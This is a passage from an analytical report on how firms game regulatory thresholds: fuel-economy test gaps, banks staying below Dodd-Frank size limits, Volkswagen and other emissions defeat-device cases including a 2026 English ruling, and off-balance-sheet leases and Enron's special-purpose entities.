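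Drivers may also have become less careful because more efficient cars are cheaper to run. If so, the gap should have been wider and grown faster among diesels, which are about 30 per cent more efficient than petrol cars, but neither was the case. Most of the drivers did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That would affect the size of the gap, but it would explain the increase only if they had become steadily more wasteful compared with everyone else.

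The gap grew at all ten of the largest brands in the data and was widest at Renault, Toyota and Ford. It grew by similar amounts for most cars. This makes sense if gaming consists mainly of preparing test cars, because a trick that works on one model will usually work on the next at little extra cost. A limit on the fleet average also gives a manufacturer a reason to use the trick on every car it sells.

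The evidence that the rule caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Every manufacturer faced the same limit at about the same time, and the EU announced it years before it could fine anyone, so there is no unregulated comparison group like Sallee and Slemrod's light trucks. Reynaert and Sallee describe their evidence as suggestive, though they cannot think of a plausible alternative explanation. They also cite a 2017 study by Tanaka of Japan, where the standard has steps. Tanaka compared the gap for cars on either side of a step and found evidence of gaming there too.

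Fuel receipts show how much fuel a car burns but not why. A 50 per cent gap could come from taped seams, an engine tuned to the test, or software that detects the test and changes how the engine runs. European rules tolerated at least some of these, so an investigator would have to examine the car or the manufacturer's documents to know whether anyone had broken the law. The Travelcard data also cover only fuel, and a car could match its official fuel consumption while emitting far more nitrogen oxides than the law allows.

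Reynaert and Sallee estimated that the difference between reported and actual reductions was worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, assuming that the Dutch gap applied throughout Europe and that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $40 of harm. That implies the official figures overstated reductions by about 30 million tonnes a year. The harm caused by gaming may have been different, because nobody knows what manufacturers would have done under an honest test, or whether the EU would have set such a strict limit if manufacturers could not have gamed it.

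### Banks that stay below a threshold

Some thresholds apply to the firm itself. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on American banks with more assets. A bank with more than $10 billion had to run annual stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe recession, and accept examinations by a new consumer protection agency. It also faced a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments, which roughly halved the average fee. At $50 billion, the requirements became much heavier and included larger capital reserves and a plan for winding the bank up. The rules count the assets of the whole group, so a bank can't avoid them by dividing itself into smaller subsidiaries.

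Several studies have looked for bunching at these thresholds, using slightly different methods. *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018) divided the number of banks up to 20 per cent below each threshold by the number up to 20 per cent above it, and compared this ratio in three years before the crisis with the ratio in 2015 to 2017. *Fear of $10 Billion* (Morgan and Yang, 2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, took every quarterly report from a bank with assets of $9 billion to $11 billion and calculated how many were below $10 billion, in roughly five years on each side of the Act. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) compared the number of banks with assets of $10 billion to $11 billion with the number with $9 billion to $10 billion.

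| Study | Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Warusawitharana | Banks just below $10 billion for each bank just above | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Hou and Warusawitharana | The same at $50 billion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Hou and Warusawitharana | The same at $25 billion, where no rule changes | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Liberty Street Economics | Share of reports from $9–11 billion banks that are below $10 billion | 48% | 77% |
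| Alvero and colleagues | Banks just above $10 billion for each bank just below | 1.09 | 0.42 |

All three studies found a clear change at $10 billion. Morgan and Yang found no similar change between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, and Alvero and colleagues found none at $20 billion or $40 billion, so banks were not just attracted to round numbers. In Hou and Warusawitharana's counts, the average number of banks between $8 billion and $10 billion more than doubled, from 10.5 to 22.6, while the number between $10 billion and $12 billion hardly changed. The bunching arose because banks grew towards the threshold as the economy and prices grew, and many of them then stopped growing.

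The evidence at $50 billion is much thinner, because few banks are that large. Hou and Warusawitharana's ratio of 2.4 came from an average of 3.4 banks below the threshold and 1.8 above it. Morgan and Yang looked at the same threshold and found no systematic evidence in either direction.

Regulators later allowed a better test by replacing the $50 billion threshold for large-bank rules, from 2020, with new thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. In the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), Siedlarek and Wang compared bank sizes before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. The bunching below $50 billion faded, and banks grew past that size about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion.

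These numbers are small too. Only five banks crossed $100 billion under the new rules, and four crossed $250 billion. Banks were also growing quickly in those years because of pandemic relief payments and then inflation, which might explain why more of them passed $50 billion, but not why others began to gather below $100 billion.

### What staying small costs a bank

Alvero and colleagues used the bunching to estimate how much the rules cost. A bank that would naturally be a little larger than $10 billion can stay below the threshold and give up some profit, or grow and pay for compliance. One bank will be exactly indifferent between the two. If s is the size that this bank would have chosen without the rules, divided by the threshold, the cost of the rules as a share of its profit is:

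Cost = 1 − (1 + ln s) / s

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that a bank must pay steadily higher interest to attract more funds. Alvero and colleagues estimated that the indifferent bank would have had about $11 billion of assets, so s is about 1.1 and the cost comes to about 0.4 per cent of profit. Their exact estimate was 0.41 per cent, with a further 0.11 per cent at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion of assets, that is about $4.2 million a year. Surveys of the industry had produced much larger figures, and one put the cost at 9.9 per cent of profit.

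The formula also shows why even a modest compliance cost can cause heavy bunching below a threshold. A bank that holds itself to $10 billion instead of $11 billion gives up 9 per cent of its size but only 0.4 per cent of its profit, because the last loans it would have made earn almost nothing after funding costs. After Congress relaxed some of the rules in 2018, Alvero and colleagues' estimate of the cost at $10 billion fell by about half, and the extra cost at $50 billion almost disappeared.

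Most banks seem to delay crossing the threshold rather than avoid it permanently. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that after the Act, banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. A large purchase immediately spreads the new compliance costs over a bigger bank. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. This is hard to reconcile with the cluster of banks that Hou and Warusawitharana found below the threshold from 2015 to 2017, unless many of those banks had only recently grown to that size or the two studies drew their samples differently.

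Researchers also disagree about who is hurt by the delay. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their lending more slowly, which would hurt borrowers. Ballew and colleagues found slower growth in banks' securities holdings but no change in small business lending. In their data, the delay hurt the banks, which earned a lower return on their assets while they waited, and perhaps the financial system, because the banks they eventually bought were larger and riskier than usual.

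Hou and Warusawitharana cite a study of the debit card fee cap by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, which concluded that banks subject to the cap did not try to stay below $10 billion. The banks raised other charges on customers' accounts to recover some of the lost income.

None of these studies can establish whether a particular bank stayed small to avoid the rules, because a bank might also pause its growth for lack of good borrowers or while it looks for another bank to buy. Staying small on purpose is legal, and whether it does any harm depends on what the threshold was for. A car rated at 14.5 instead of 14.4 pollutes almost as much as before, but a bank that stops growing at $250 billion is smaller, and its failure would do less damage than a larger bank's. Morgan and Yang suggest that regulators who want to restrain the largest banks might welcome this effect. The argument is weaker at $10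 billion, where the evidence of bunching is strongest, because a bank of that size is not considered important to the stability of the financial system.

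## Investigations of emissions defeat devices

Investigators can sometimes establish what a particular company did and why, which statistics cannot do. In a few emissions cases, they have obtained the engine software and the company's emails, and in the best documented case they also obtained a confession. Most of these cases concern nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form when fuel burns at high temperature. NOx harms people's health, particularly in towns, and helps form ozone and fine particles. A new car that exceeds the legal limit in its official test cannot be sold, so the notch is much larger than a step in a fuel tax.

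### What the law forbids

Every modern engine has a computer that constantly adjusts its emissions controls, so banning such adjustments would ban every modern engine. American law instead allows them but requires manufacturers to explain them. The U.S. Department of Justice described the rules in its January 2017 plea agreement with Volkswagen. An "auxiliary emission control device" is any part of a vehicle's design that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or gear in order to turn on, turn off, delay or modify any part of the emissions controls. A manufacturer may fit such devices, but it must describe and justify each one when it applies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for the certificate needed to sell the car.

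A device in a vehicle is a defeat device if it weakens the emissions controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law makes exceptions where the official test substantially covers those conditions, where the vehicle needs the device to prevent damage or an accident, and where the device only helps the engine start.

The European Union adopted nearly the same wording in 2007, with similar exceptions for protecting the engine and operating the vehicle safely. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, an English High Court case about diesel cars, Cockerill (2026) remarked that the EU had defined "defeat device" "less than helpfully". She divided the definition into six elements, two of which cause most of the difficulty.

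The definition of a defeat device is unclear in two places. It requires that the device sense temperature or speed "for the purpose of" changing how the emissions controls work. Almost every device in an engine computer does that on purpose, so the phrase could cover nearly all of them, or only those that engineers wrote to beat the test. The definition also depends on what counts as normal use. A control that weakens at −30°C would rarely matter in Europe, but one that weakens at 10°C would matter on many days of the year.

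### Cases before Volkswagen

Disputes over defeat devices predate computerized engine controls. In 1973 the EPA told Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota to stop using switches that turned off pollution controls in cold weather. The companies complied but denied that the switches were defeat devices and said they made engines more efficient. Volkswagen had fitted two temperature-sensing switches without disclosing them. In a settlement with the EPA in the early 1970s, it paid $120,000 and admitted no wrongdoing. Volkswagen disclosed the switches in its application for the 1974 model year, and removed them after the EPA rejected them.

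The 1995 General Motors case is more awkward because the engineers had a real problem to solve. Some Cadillacs tended to stall, and the engineers fixed this by programming the engine to burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning or heater was on. The EPA ran its tests with both switched off. In ordinary use, the cars could emit up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, against a limit of 3.4, so the result on the road was much the same as if the engineers had set out to cheat. General Motors recalled 470,000 cars and paid an $11 million fine, but called the alleged violation "a matter of interpretation".

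The pattern was clearer in the 1998 settlements with seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo Trucks. Software in the engines kept the pollution controls working during the 20-minute laboratory test and turned them off during steady highway driving, when the trucks emitted up to three times the NOx limit. The companies paid $83.4 million in fines and agreed to spend more than $1 billion to correct the problem. The settlements should have made the EPA's view clear to any carmaker that planned to do the same thing a few years later.

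### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a 2-litre diesel engine that it hoped would greatly increase its US car sales. The engine would have to meet the Tier 2 emissions limits, which US regulators had adopted in 1998 and applied in full from the 2007 model year. For these cars the NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile. Euro 5, the European standard that took effect a few years later, allowed about four times as much, at 0.18 grams per kilometre.

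Engineers had several ways to cut NOx, each with a drawback. Exhaust gas recirculation returns some exhaust to the engine, lowering the oxygen level and temperature so that less NOx forms. But the fuel then burns less well, and the car generally uses more fuel and emits more soot. A NOx trap stores the gases in the exhaust system and has to purge them periodically. Selective catalytic reduction sprays a solution of urea and water, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to break the gases down. The solution needs a tank, which takes up space and has to be refilled.

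Volkswagen admitted in the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement that the project's supervisors had concluded they could not design a diesel that met the limit and that enough Americans would want to buy. According to the statement, Volkswagen engineers then borrowed an idea from Audi, a subsidiary, which had developed software with one mode for the test and another for the road. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. That autumn other engineers took their objections to the supervisor in charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

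The software relied on the EPA's test being public. A technician puts the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still, and drives it through a fixed pattern of speeds. When the software detected that pattern, the car ran in what engineers called "dyno mode" and met the limit. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", with much weaker emissions controls, and emitted up to 35 times the NOx limit.

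Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which the exhaust system could not withstand for long. Instead of reporting the fault and its cause, they made the software better at recognising a test. Cars would now start in street mode and switch to dyno mode only when the software detected a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. A senior supervisor approved this in April 2013. Volkswagen later installed the change in cars already on the road during routine maintenance, and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

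Audi cheated differently with its larger 3-litre engine, using software that injected less AdBlue on the road than in the test. This allowed Audi to fit a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room for luggage, and let drivers go further between services. Volkswagen admitted that both features made the cars easier to sell.

Buyers of the 2-litre cars also benefited from the deception. In October 2015 the magazine *Consumer Reports* tried to measure this benefit by disconnecting the rear wheel-speed sensors of two diesel Jettas so that they would behave as if on a dynamometer. Fuel economy fell from 50 to 46 miles per gallon in a 2011 car and from 53 to 50 in a 2015 one. The older car also took 0.6 seconds longer to reach 60 miles per hour, and the newer one 0.1 seconds longer. These figures are rough because the magazine had to guess how to trigger the test mode. They suggest that cheating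 made the cars slightly quicker and more fuel-efficient, while harming the people who breathed the exhaust.

Volkswagen's cars met the NOx limit only in the laboratory, whereas a car designed to just meet a limit keeps its small improvement on the road. The cheating was also harder to spot than the taped seams and missing mirrors of the old European fuel test. An inspector could in principle have found those by comparing the test car with one from a showroom, but Volkswagen could submit the same car it sold, with the same parts and software, and pass. The EPA's test relied on cars treating their exhaust in much the same way wherever they were driven, and Volkswagen's engineers had programmed theirs to behave differently on the road.

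### The road tests in California

The case against Volkswagen began with researchers who were not specifically looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test vehicles in real operating conditions instead of in the official test. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three diesel cars with portable equipment that measures exhaust while the car is moving. They drove the cars over set routes in California that represented driving conditions in large American cities, and drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. They also tested two of the cars on a dynamometer at a laboratory of the state's air-quality regulator, the California Air Resources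 Board.

Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit on the road, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to the university news article *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015). The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* later gave a maximum of 40 times the limit for the wider range of Volkswagen cars. The third car, a BMW, did not exceed the limit on this scale, which made it harder to blame the roads or the equipment for the Volkswagens' results.

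A study of three cars could reveal a serious problem in two of them but not its cause, because software, a faulty part or an unsuitable catalyst might all produce high readings. For well over a year, Volkswagen's employees exploited this uncertainty by giving regulators false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems, and proposing repairs that they knew would not address the cause. California's officials tested more cars themselves and asked increasingly detailed questions.

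Regulators finally put pressure on Volkswagen by threatening not to certify its 2016 models. In August 2015, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the California regulator that continued to hide the software. At the meeting, on 19 August, an employee ignored instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. It then told the agencies that three generations of the engine had a second calibration intended to run only in certification tests, according to DieselNet's trade news report *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA issued a public notice of violation on 18 September.

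On 2 November 2015 the EPA issued a second notice of violation, covering 3-litre cars, and Volkswagen denied the same day that it had installed forbidden software in them. Later that month, Audi representatives met the EPA, admitted that the cars had three undisclosed control devices, and conceded that one was a defeat device.

Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It had already agreed to settlements covering the cars on the road and the environmental damage, worth $14.7 billion for the 2-litre cars and $1 billion for the 3-litre ones. These sums total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of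 the roughly 590,000 affected cars sold in the United States. The software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Controls that weaken in the cold

Most cases are less clear than Volkswagen's. Many European diesels recirculated their exhaust fully only within a certain range of air temperatures, which engineers call a thermal window. Laboratories ran the old European test at 20 to 30°C. A car whose window started at 15°C would therefore pass with its controls working fully, but emit more NOx on an ordinary winter morning. The software in such a car only has to measure the temperature, which it might do for many good reasons, and does not need to detect the test.

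Manufacturers argue that they have such a reason. In cold conditions, soot and moisture can build up in the recirculation system and clog its valves and coolers. Less recirculation also usually improves fuel economy and lowers carbon dioxide emissions. In the English case, some carmakers argued that it makes no sense to cut NOx if doing so increases carbon dioxide, and that the law gives them wide discretion to balance one pollutant against another. Others argued that the law bans only true cheating, such as Volkswagen's.

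The Court of Justice of the European Union took a much stricter view. In December 2020, in a French case about software that recognised the official test, it decided that manufacturers could not use the engine-protection exception just to keep an engine clean or slow its ageing. The exception covered only a risk of sudden damage that would make the car dangerous to drive. In July 2022 the court ruled on Austrian cases about Volkswagen cars whose recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C. It found that these temperatures were not representative of normal driving in Europe, so limiting full recirculation to them weakened the controls in normal use. It added that the exception could not cover a control that would have to be weakened for most of the year to protect the engine, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

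The judge in the largest English case on these questions did not have to follow the 2022 ruling, because judgments the EU court made after 2020 do not bind courts in England. About 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued many manufacturers. The trial began in October 2025, and Cockerill gave judgment on 10 July 2026. Her judgment covered 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The owners alleged about 40 defeat devices and claimed that about seven of them recognised the test. Nobody alleged that any car contained the same device as Volkswagen's.

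Cockerill thought both sides had taken extreme positions. The owners argued that emissions controls should work about as well at −15°C or 40°C as in the test, unless the car was starting or both the engine and the car's safety were at risk. On that view, a device that cut recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point for a moment at −10°C would be illegal, and almost every diesel of the period would contain an illegal device. Some manufacturers' arguments would have come close to letting them do as they liked as long as the car passed the test.

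According to *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), an official summary of the High Court's ruling, the judge chose a narrow definition of a defeat device. The device must sense some feature of the test, which can include the test's boundary, and its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better when it senses that a test is under way. Showing that the controls work less well outside the test is not enough. Both sides agreed that the law at the time did not require these cars to meet the test limits in any other conditions.

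Most of the allegations failed under this definition. Cockerill cleared Ford, Renault and Nissan, but ruled against a device that controlled engine coolant temperature in some Mercedes cars and a fuel injection method in some older Peugeot-Citroën cars. Mercedes had removed its device in an update in December 2015. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represents some of the owners, counted three sample cars with illegal devices, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns.

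Cockerill also found that the Mercedes device did not make the emissions controls any less effective, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026), a newspaper report. A definition based on purpose can therefore prohibit a device that did not affect emissions and allow one that added a lot of NOx but had some other purpose. A definition based on effect avoids this problem, but it also covers the adjustments engineers make for cold weather, and it relies on exceptions to separate legitimate adjustments from cheating.

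Cockerill disagreed with the EU court on some points, but she agreed that the engine-protection exception requires an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving, and that the manufacturer has to prove it. In England, though, the question rarely arises, because an owner must first prove that the device had the forbidden purpose. She also concluded that if a higher court preferred a broader definition, more defeat devices would be established, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer, but most of the allegations would still fail. Some would fail because the devices operated only outside the conditions that drivers commonly and regularly meet, and others because the owners had not proved that the controls became less effective.

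An appeal is likely. Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, told reporters that they were considering one, and Stellantis maintained that all its vehicles comply with the rules. The car owners' lawyers were also considering an appeal, and called the definition significantly narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe. The ruling binds the parties to all 13 English group actions over diesel emissions (Mondaq, *Dieselgate England*, 2026). Owners can in principle sue for a breach of the emissions rules, and a further trial, scheduled for October 2026, will decide what, if anything, the manufacturers owe them.

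### Settlements since Volkswagen

After the Volkswagen case, the EPA tested more diesels and accused Fiat Chrysler of installing undisclosed software in about 100,000 Jeeps and Ram pickup trucks. The company settled in 2019 for about $800 million, including repairs and payments to owners, without admitting liability. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy charge in 2022.

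Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlements, agreed in December 2023 to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over about 960,000 engines in Ram pickups and to spend $325 million on remedies. The Justice Department alleged that about 630,000 of the engines had defeat devices and that the other 330,000 had control devices that Cummins had not disclosed. The company did not admit wrongdoing. The American disclosure rule is useful in cases like the second group, because the government can penalise a manufacturer for hiding a device without first proving that it was there to beat the test.

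In January 2025, Hino Motors, a Japanese truck maker controlled by Toyota, agreed to plead guilty in the United States and pay more than $1.6 billion after admitting that its engineers had altered emissions test data and made up results for tests they had never run. This was illegal concealment that required no sophisticated software. A more realistic test would not have prevented it, because the engineers falsified the results the EPA received.

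European penalties were often much smaller. Researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences tested an Opel Zafira, a front-wheel-drive car, on rollers that could turn either two of its wheels or all four. When only the front wheels turned, as in the official test, the car stayed within the Euro 6 limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. When the rear wheels turned as well, as on a road, it emitted twice the limit with a cold engine and three to four times as much as the limit with a warm one. Opel called the tests untrustworthy and denied using a defeat device. It paid a fine of €64.8 million in Germany in 2021.

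In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic devices. The announcement did not change the legal definition of a defeat device, and the charges against Volkswagen had also included fraud and obstruction of justice.

### How common defeat devices are

The Volkswagen file is unusually good evidence of how a company cheated and what its staff intended, because it records who objected, who overruled them and how the software changed over several years. It still has gaps. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents when they learned that lawyers were about to order them to keep everything, although the company later recovered many of the documents. Prosecutors and the company agreed on the wording of the statement of facts, and the "supervisors"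 in it all ranked below the management board, so it does not establish what the board knew.

Case files are a poor guide to how many other companies use defeat devices. Investigators open a file when they already suspect cheating, and Volkswagen came under suspicion because a research group happened to include two of its cars in a three-car study. The number of settlements depends on how much cheating there is, how hard regulators look and how much they can prove. Researchers also cannot measure cheating by counting the cars that pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, because that gap can have innocent causes. ICCT (2020), writing about the need for more road data in the United States, still listed undiscovered defeat devices among the open questions.

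The English trial examined a wider group of cars. Experts restored the original software in the sample vehicles, tested them in the laboratory and on the road, and produced more than 10,000 pages of reports. Cockerill still concluded that none of their methods for isolating the effect of a single setting on NOx was entirely satisfactory. The sample was also not random, because the judges managing the litigation had chosen the lead manufacturers partly to cover a range of technologies, and owners were already suing all of them. Three of the 20 cars had an illegal device under Cockerill's definition, and that number will rise without further testing if an appeal court adopts a broader one.

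## Transactions built around accounting bright lines

Companies have often rewritten contracts to keep money they owe off their balance sheets. An airline, for example, might shorten an aircraft lease by a month. American investigators and regulators have described in detail three such practices, all with accounting that depended on a percentage: leases, the partnerships that the energy company Enron used in the 1990s, and the short-term loans that the investment bank Lehman Brothers took before it collapsed in 2008.

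### Why companies want debt off the balance sheet

Lenders and investors often judge how safe a company is by the ratio of its debt to its equity, which is what would be left for shareholders after the company paid everything it owed. A company that leaves some of its debt off its balance sheet looks safer and may be able to borrow at a lower rate.

Credit ratings can make this gradual advantage jump at a cutoff. Sunder points out that a bond that barely qualifies as investment grade is worth much more than one that barely fails. Enron needed an investment-grade rating to run its energy-trading business. In June 2008, a Lehman executive calculated that a one-step cut in the bank's rating would force it to give its trading partners $1.7 billion of extra collateral, and a two-step cut would require $3.4 billion.

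Counting leases as debt can change these ratios substantially. A review of research published by the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, describes a 1991 study by Imhoff and colleagues. They recalculated the accounts of seven American firms that leased heavily and seven similar firms that leased less, as if the firms had borrowed to buy what they leased. Debt-to-equity ratios rose by 191 per cent at the firms that leased heavily and 47 per cent at the others. Return on assets, a common measure of profitability, fell by 34 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

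### The four tests for a lease

A company that rents a van for a week has not bought it. A company that signs an unbreakable lease for a machine's whole working life has more or less bought the machine on credit. Before 1976, American companies rarely had to record either kind of lease as a debt. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, then tried to separate the two. Under FASB's *Accounting for Leases* (1976), usually known as FAS 13, a company had to treat a lease as a purchase if it met any one of these tests:

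- The company would own the asset by the end of the lease.
- The company had an option to buy the asset at a price low enough to make it reasonably certain, when the lease began, that it would do so.
- The lease ran for 75 per cent or more of the asset's estimated economic life.
- The minimum payments had a present value of 90 per cent or more of the asset's fair value.

A lease that meets one of the tests is a capital lease, and the company records the asset and a matching debt. Every other lease is an operating lease, and the company records only the rent as it falls due, although it must disclose its future payments in the notes to its accounts.

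The first two tests were easy to avoid, because an option to buy at the expected market price did not count as a bargain. The third test generally ignored options to renew at a normal rent. A company that expected to keep a machine for seven years could therefore sign a five-year lease with an option to renew for two more, and count only the five years.

### A lease that comes to 89.8 per cent

Present value is what future payments are worth today, given that money can earn interest. At 8 per cent, $225,000 due in a year is worth $208,333 now, and the same amount due in five years is worth $153,131. For five equal payments at the end of each year, the formula is:

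Present value = annual payment × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) / 0.08 = annual payment × 3.9927

Suppose a company leases a machine that costs $1 million and should last seven years. A five-year lease covers 71 per cent of the machine's life, so it fails the 75 per cent test, as the company wants. Whether the debt goes on the balance sheet then depends on the payments.

| Annual payment | Interest rate used | Present value | Share of the machine's price | Debt recorded at the start |
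|---|---|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | 8% | $898,360 | 89.8% | none |
| $226,000 | 8% | $902,352 | 90.2% | $902,352 |
| $226,000 | 8.1% | $899,979 | just under 90% | none |

An extra $1,000 a year in lease payments puts more than $900,000 of debt on the balance sheet. The third row shows that the company may not need to change the payments to remove it. FAS 13 required the company to use the interest rate it would have paid to borrow the money, unless it could find out the rate built into the lease and that rate was lower. The borrowing rate is an estimate, and raising it by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to take the debt off the balance sheet.

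The machine's owner often wanted the opposite result, because treating the lease as a sale let it report more of its profit early. FAS 13 let both sides get what they wanted. If an unrelated insurer guaranteed part of the machine's resale value, the owner could count the guarantee towards the 90 per cent, but the company leasing the machine did not have to. The IFRS Foundation reports that owners bought just enough of this insurance to reach 90 per cent, and that the practice was widely accepted. In the example, insuring about $2,400 of the resale value would be enough to keep the machine off both companies' balance sheets, if the owner also used the 8 per cent rate.

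FASB let tenants in shopping malls and other shared buildings skip the 90 per cent test if nobody could objectively determine the value of the space they rented. According to *Is Lessee Accounting Working?*, a critical review of FAS 13, tenants "uniformly asserted" that they could never estimate the value of part of a building. That left only the 75 per cent test, which compared the length of the lease with the life of the whole building, so in a building expected to last 40 years, a tenant could sign for 29 years without recording a debt.

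All of this complied with the rule, even though a company whose lease comes to 89.8 per cent owes almost as much as one whose lease comes to 90.2 per cent.

### How much lease debt companies left out

In June 2005 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission sent Congress a report on off-balance-sheet obligations, which Congress had requested after Enron's collapse. The staff examined the filings of 200 companies, the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random, and scaled up to the roughly 10,100 companies then filing accounts in the United States. They estimated that these companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion in future payments under non-cancelable operating leases, none of it on their balance sheets. Payments under capital leases, which companies did record, came to about $45 billion.

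The $1.25 trillion is a sum of future payments, so it overstates the debt that companies would have recorded. The staff noted that, discounted at 8 per cent, ten equal annual payments are worth about 67 per cent of their total, and five are worth about 80 per cent. If typical leases lasted five to ten years, the missing debt would therefore have been roughly $840 billion to $1 trillion. The $1.25 trillion is also a rough estimate, because about five-sixths of it comes from scaling up the figures for 100 randomly chosen companies, which reported only $10.5 billion in total.

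The total also does not show how much came from leases that companies engineered to fall short of the tests, because many operating leases are ordinary rentals that no sensible rule would treat as purchases. The SEC's staff reported that leases clustered just short of the tests, but they relied on company totals and their own experience of reviewing accounts. They could not compare the number of leases at 89 per cent with the number at 90, as Sallee and Slemrod did with fuel ratings. They still had no doubt about the pattern. Companies began to restructure their leases as soon as FASB issued the rule, and over the next 30 years lawyers, banks, accountants and insurers built an industry around helping them. The staff thought FAS 13 would have had a much better reputation if companies had kept signing the kinds of lease that existed when FASB wrote it.

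Leaving the number out did not necessarily help. The test in the international standard of the time was whether the payments amounted to "substantially all" of the asset's value, but the IFRS Foundation noted a widespread view that accountants read this as 90 per cent.

Defenders of operating leases reasonably argue that companies have reasons to rent besides the accounting, since a tenant can move out and the owner bears the risk that a machine becomes obsolete. Investors could also see the payments in the notes and add the debt back themselves, and the SEC's staff confirmed that credit-rating agencies and other sophisticated users often did. Imhoff and colleagues made the same adjustment, but they had to assume an interest rate, the life of the leased assets and the ratio of assets to debt. They got even more extreme results when they used a rule of thumb.

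If every reader had adjusted the accounts accurately, companies would have gained little by paying advisers to keep a lease at 89 per cent. They may have been trying to impress less careful readers. They may also have had loan agreements or bonus schemes tied to the published figures, which would not change however well investors understood the notes.

### Enron and the 3 per cent convention

A company normally has to include in its own accounts the assets and debts of any business it controls. In the 1990s, accountants usually decided who controlled a business by asking who held the votes. This worked badly for special-purpose entities (SPEs), which are companies or partnerships that a sponsor sets up for one narrow task. When creating an SPE, the sponsor often fixes in advance everything it will do, so whoever holds the votes later has nothing important to decide.

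Accountants settled on a convention for these entities, originally for those that borrowed to buy a building or equipment and lease it to a single company. The sponsor could leave the SPE out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had put a substantial amount at risk. Accountants generally treated 3 per cent of the SPE's assets as enough, although the SEC's staff had described that as a minimum, with the right figure depending on the circumstances. An SPE with $100 million of assets could therefore raise $3 million from an outsider and borrow the other $97 million, and its sponsor would record none of the debt.

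Enron used special-purpose entities (SPEs) to finance many things, including its Houston headquarters, and often had to guarantee their debts. It was investing heavily in projects that would not produce much cash for years. More borrowing would have threatened its credit rating, and issuing more shares would have reduced its earnings per share. The court-appointed examiner in Enron's bankruptcy estimated that, without its financing structures and aggressive accounting, its reported debt for 2000 would have been $22.1 billion rather than $10.2 billion. On 19 November 2001, Enron filed accounts showing about $13 billion of debt and told its bankers the same day that it owed about $38 billion. About $14 billion of the difference was off-balance-sheet debt raised through deals with SPEs. The rest was in other off-balance-sheet arrangements or was on the balance sheet but not labelled as debt.

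Enron also used SPEs to hide losses. It owned shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections, that had risen about thirtyfold, and it had agreed not to sell them yet. A fall in their price would have reduced Enron's reported profits, and insuring so many shares on the market would have been impossible or extremely expensive. Enron instead bought insurance from an SPE and gave it Enron shares to pay any claim. If both share prices fell far enough, the SPE could not pay, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

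### How Chewco fell short

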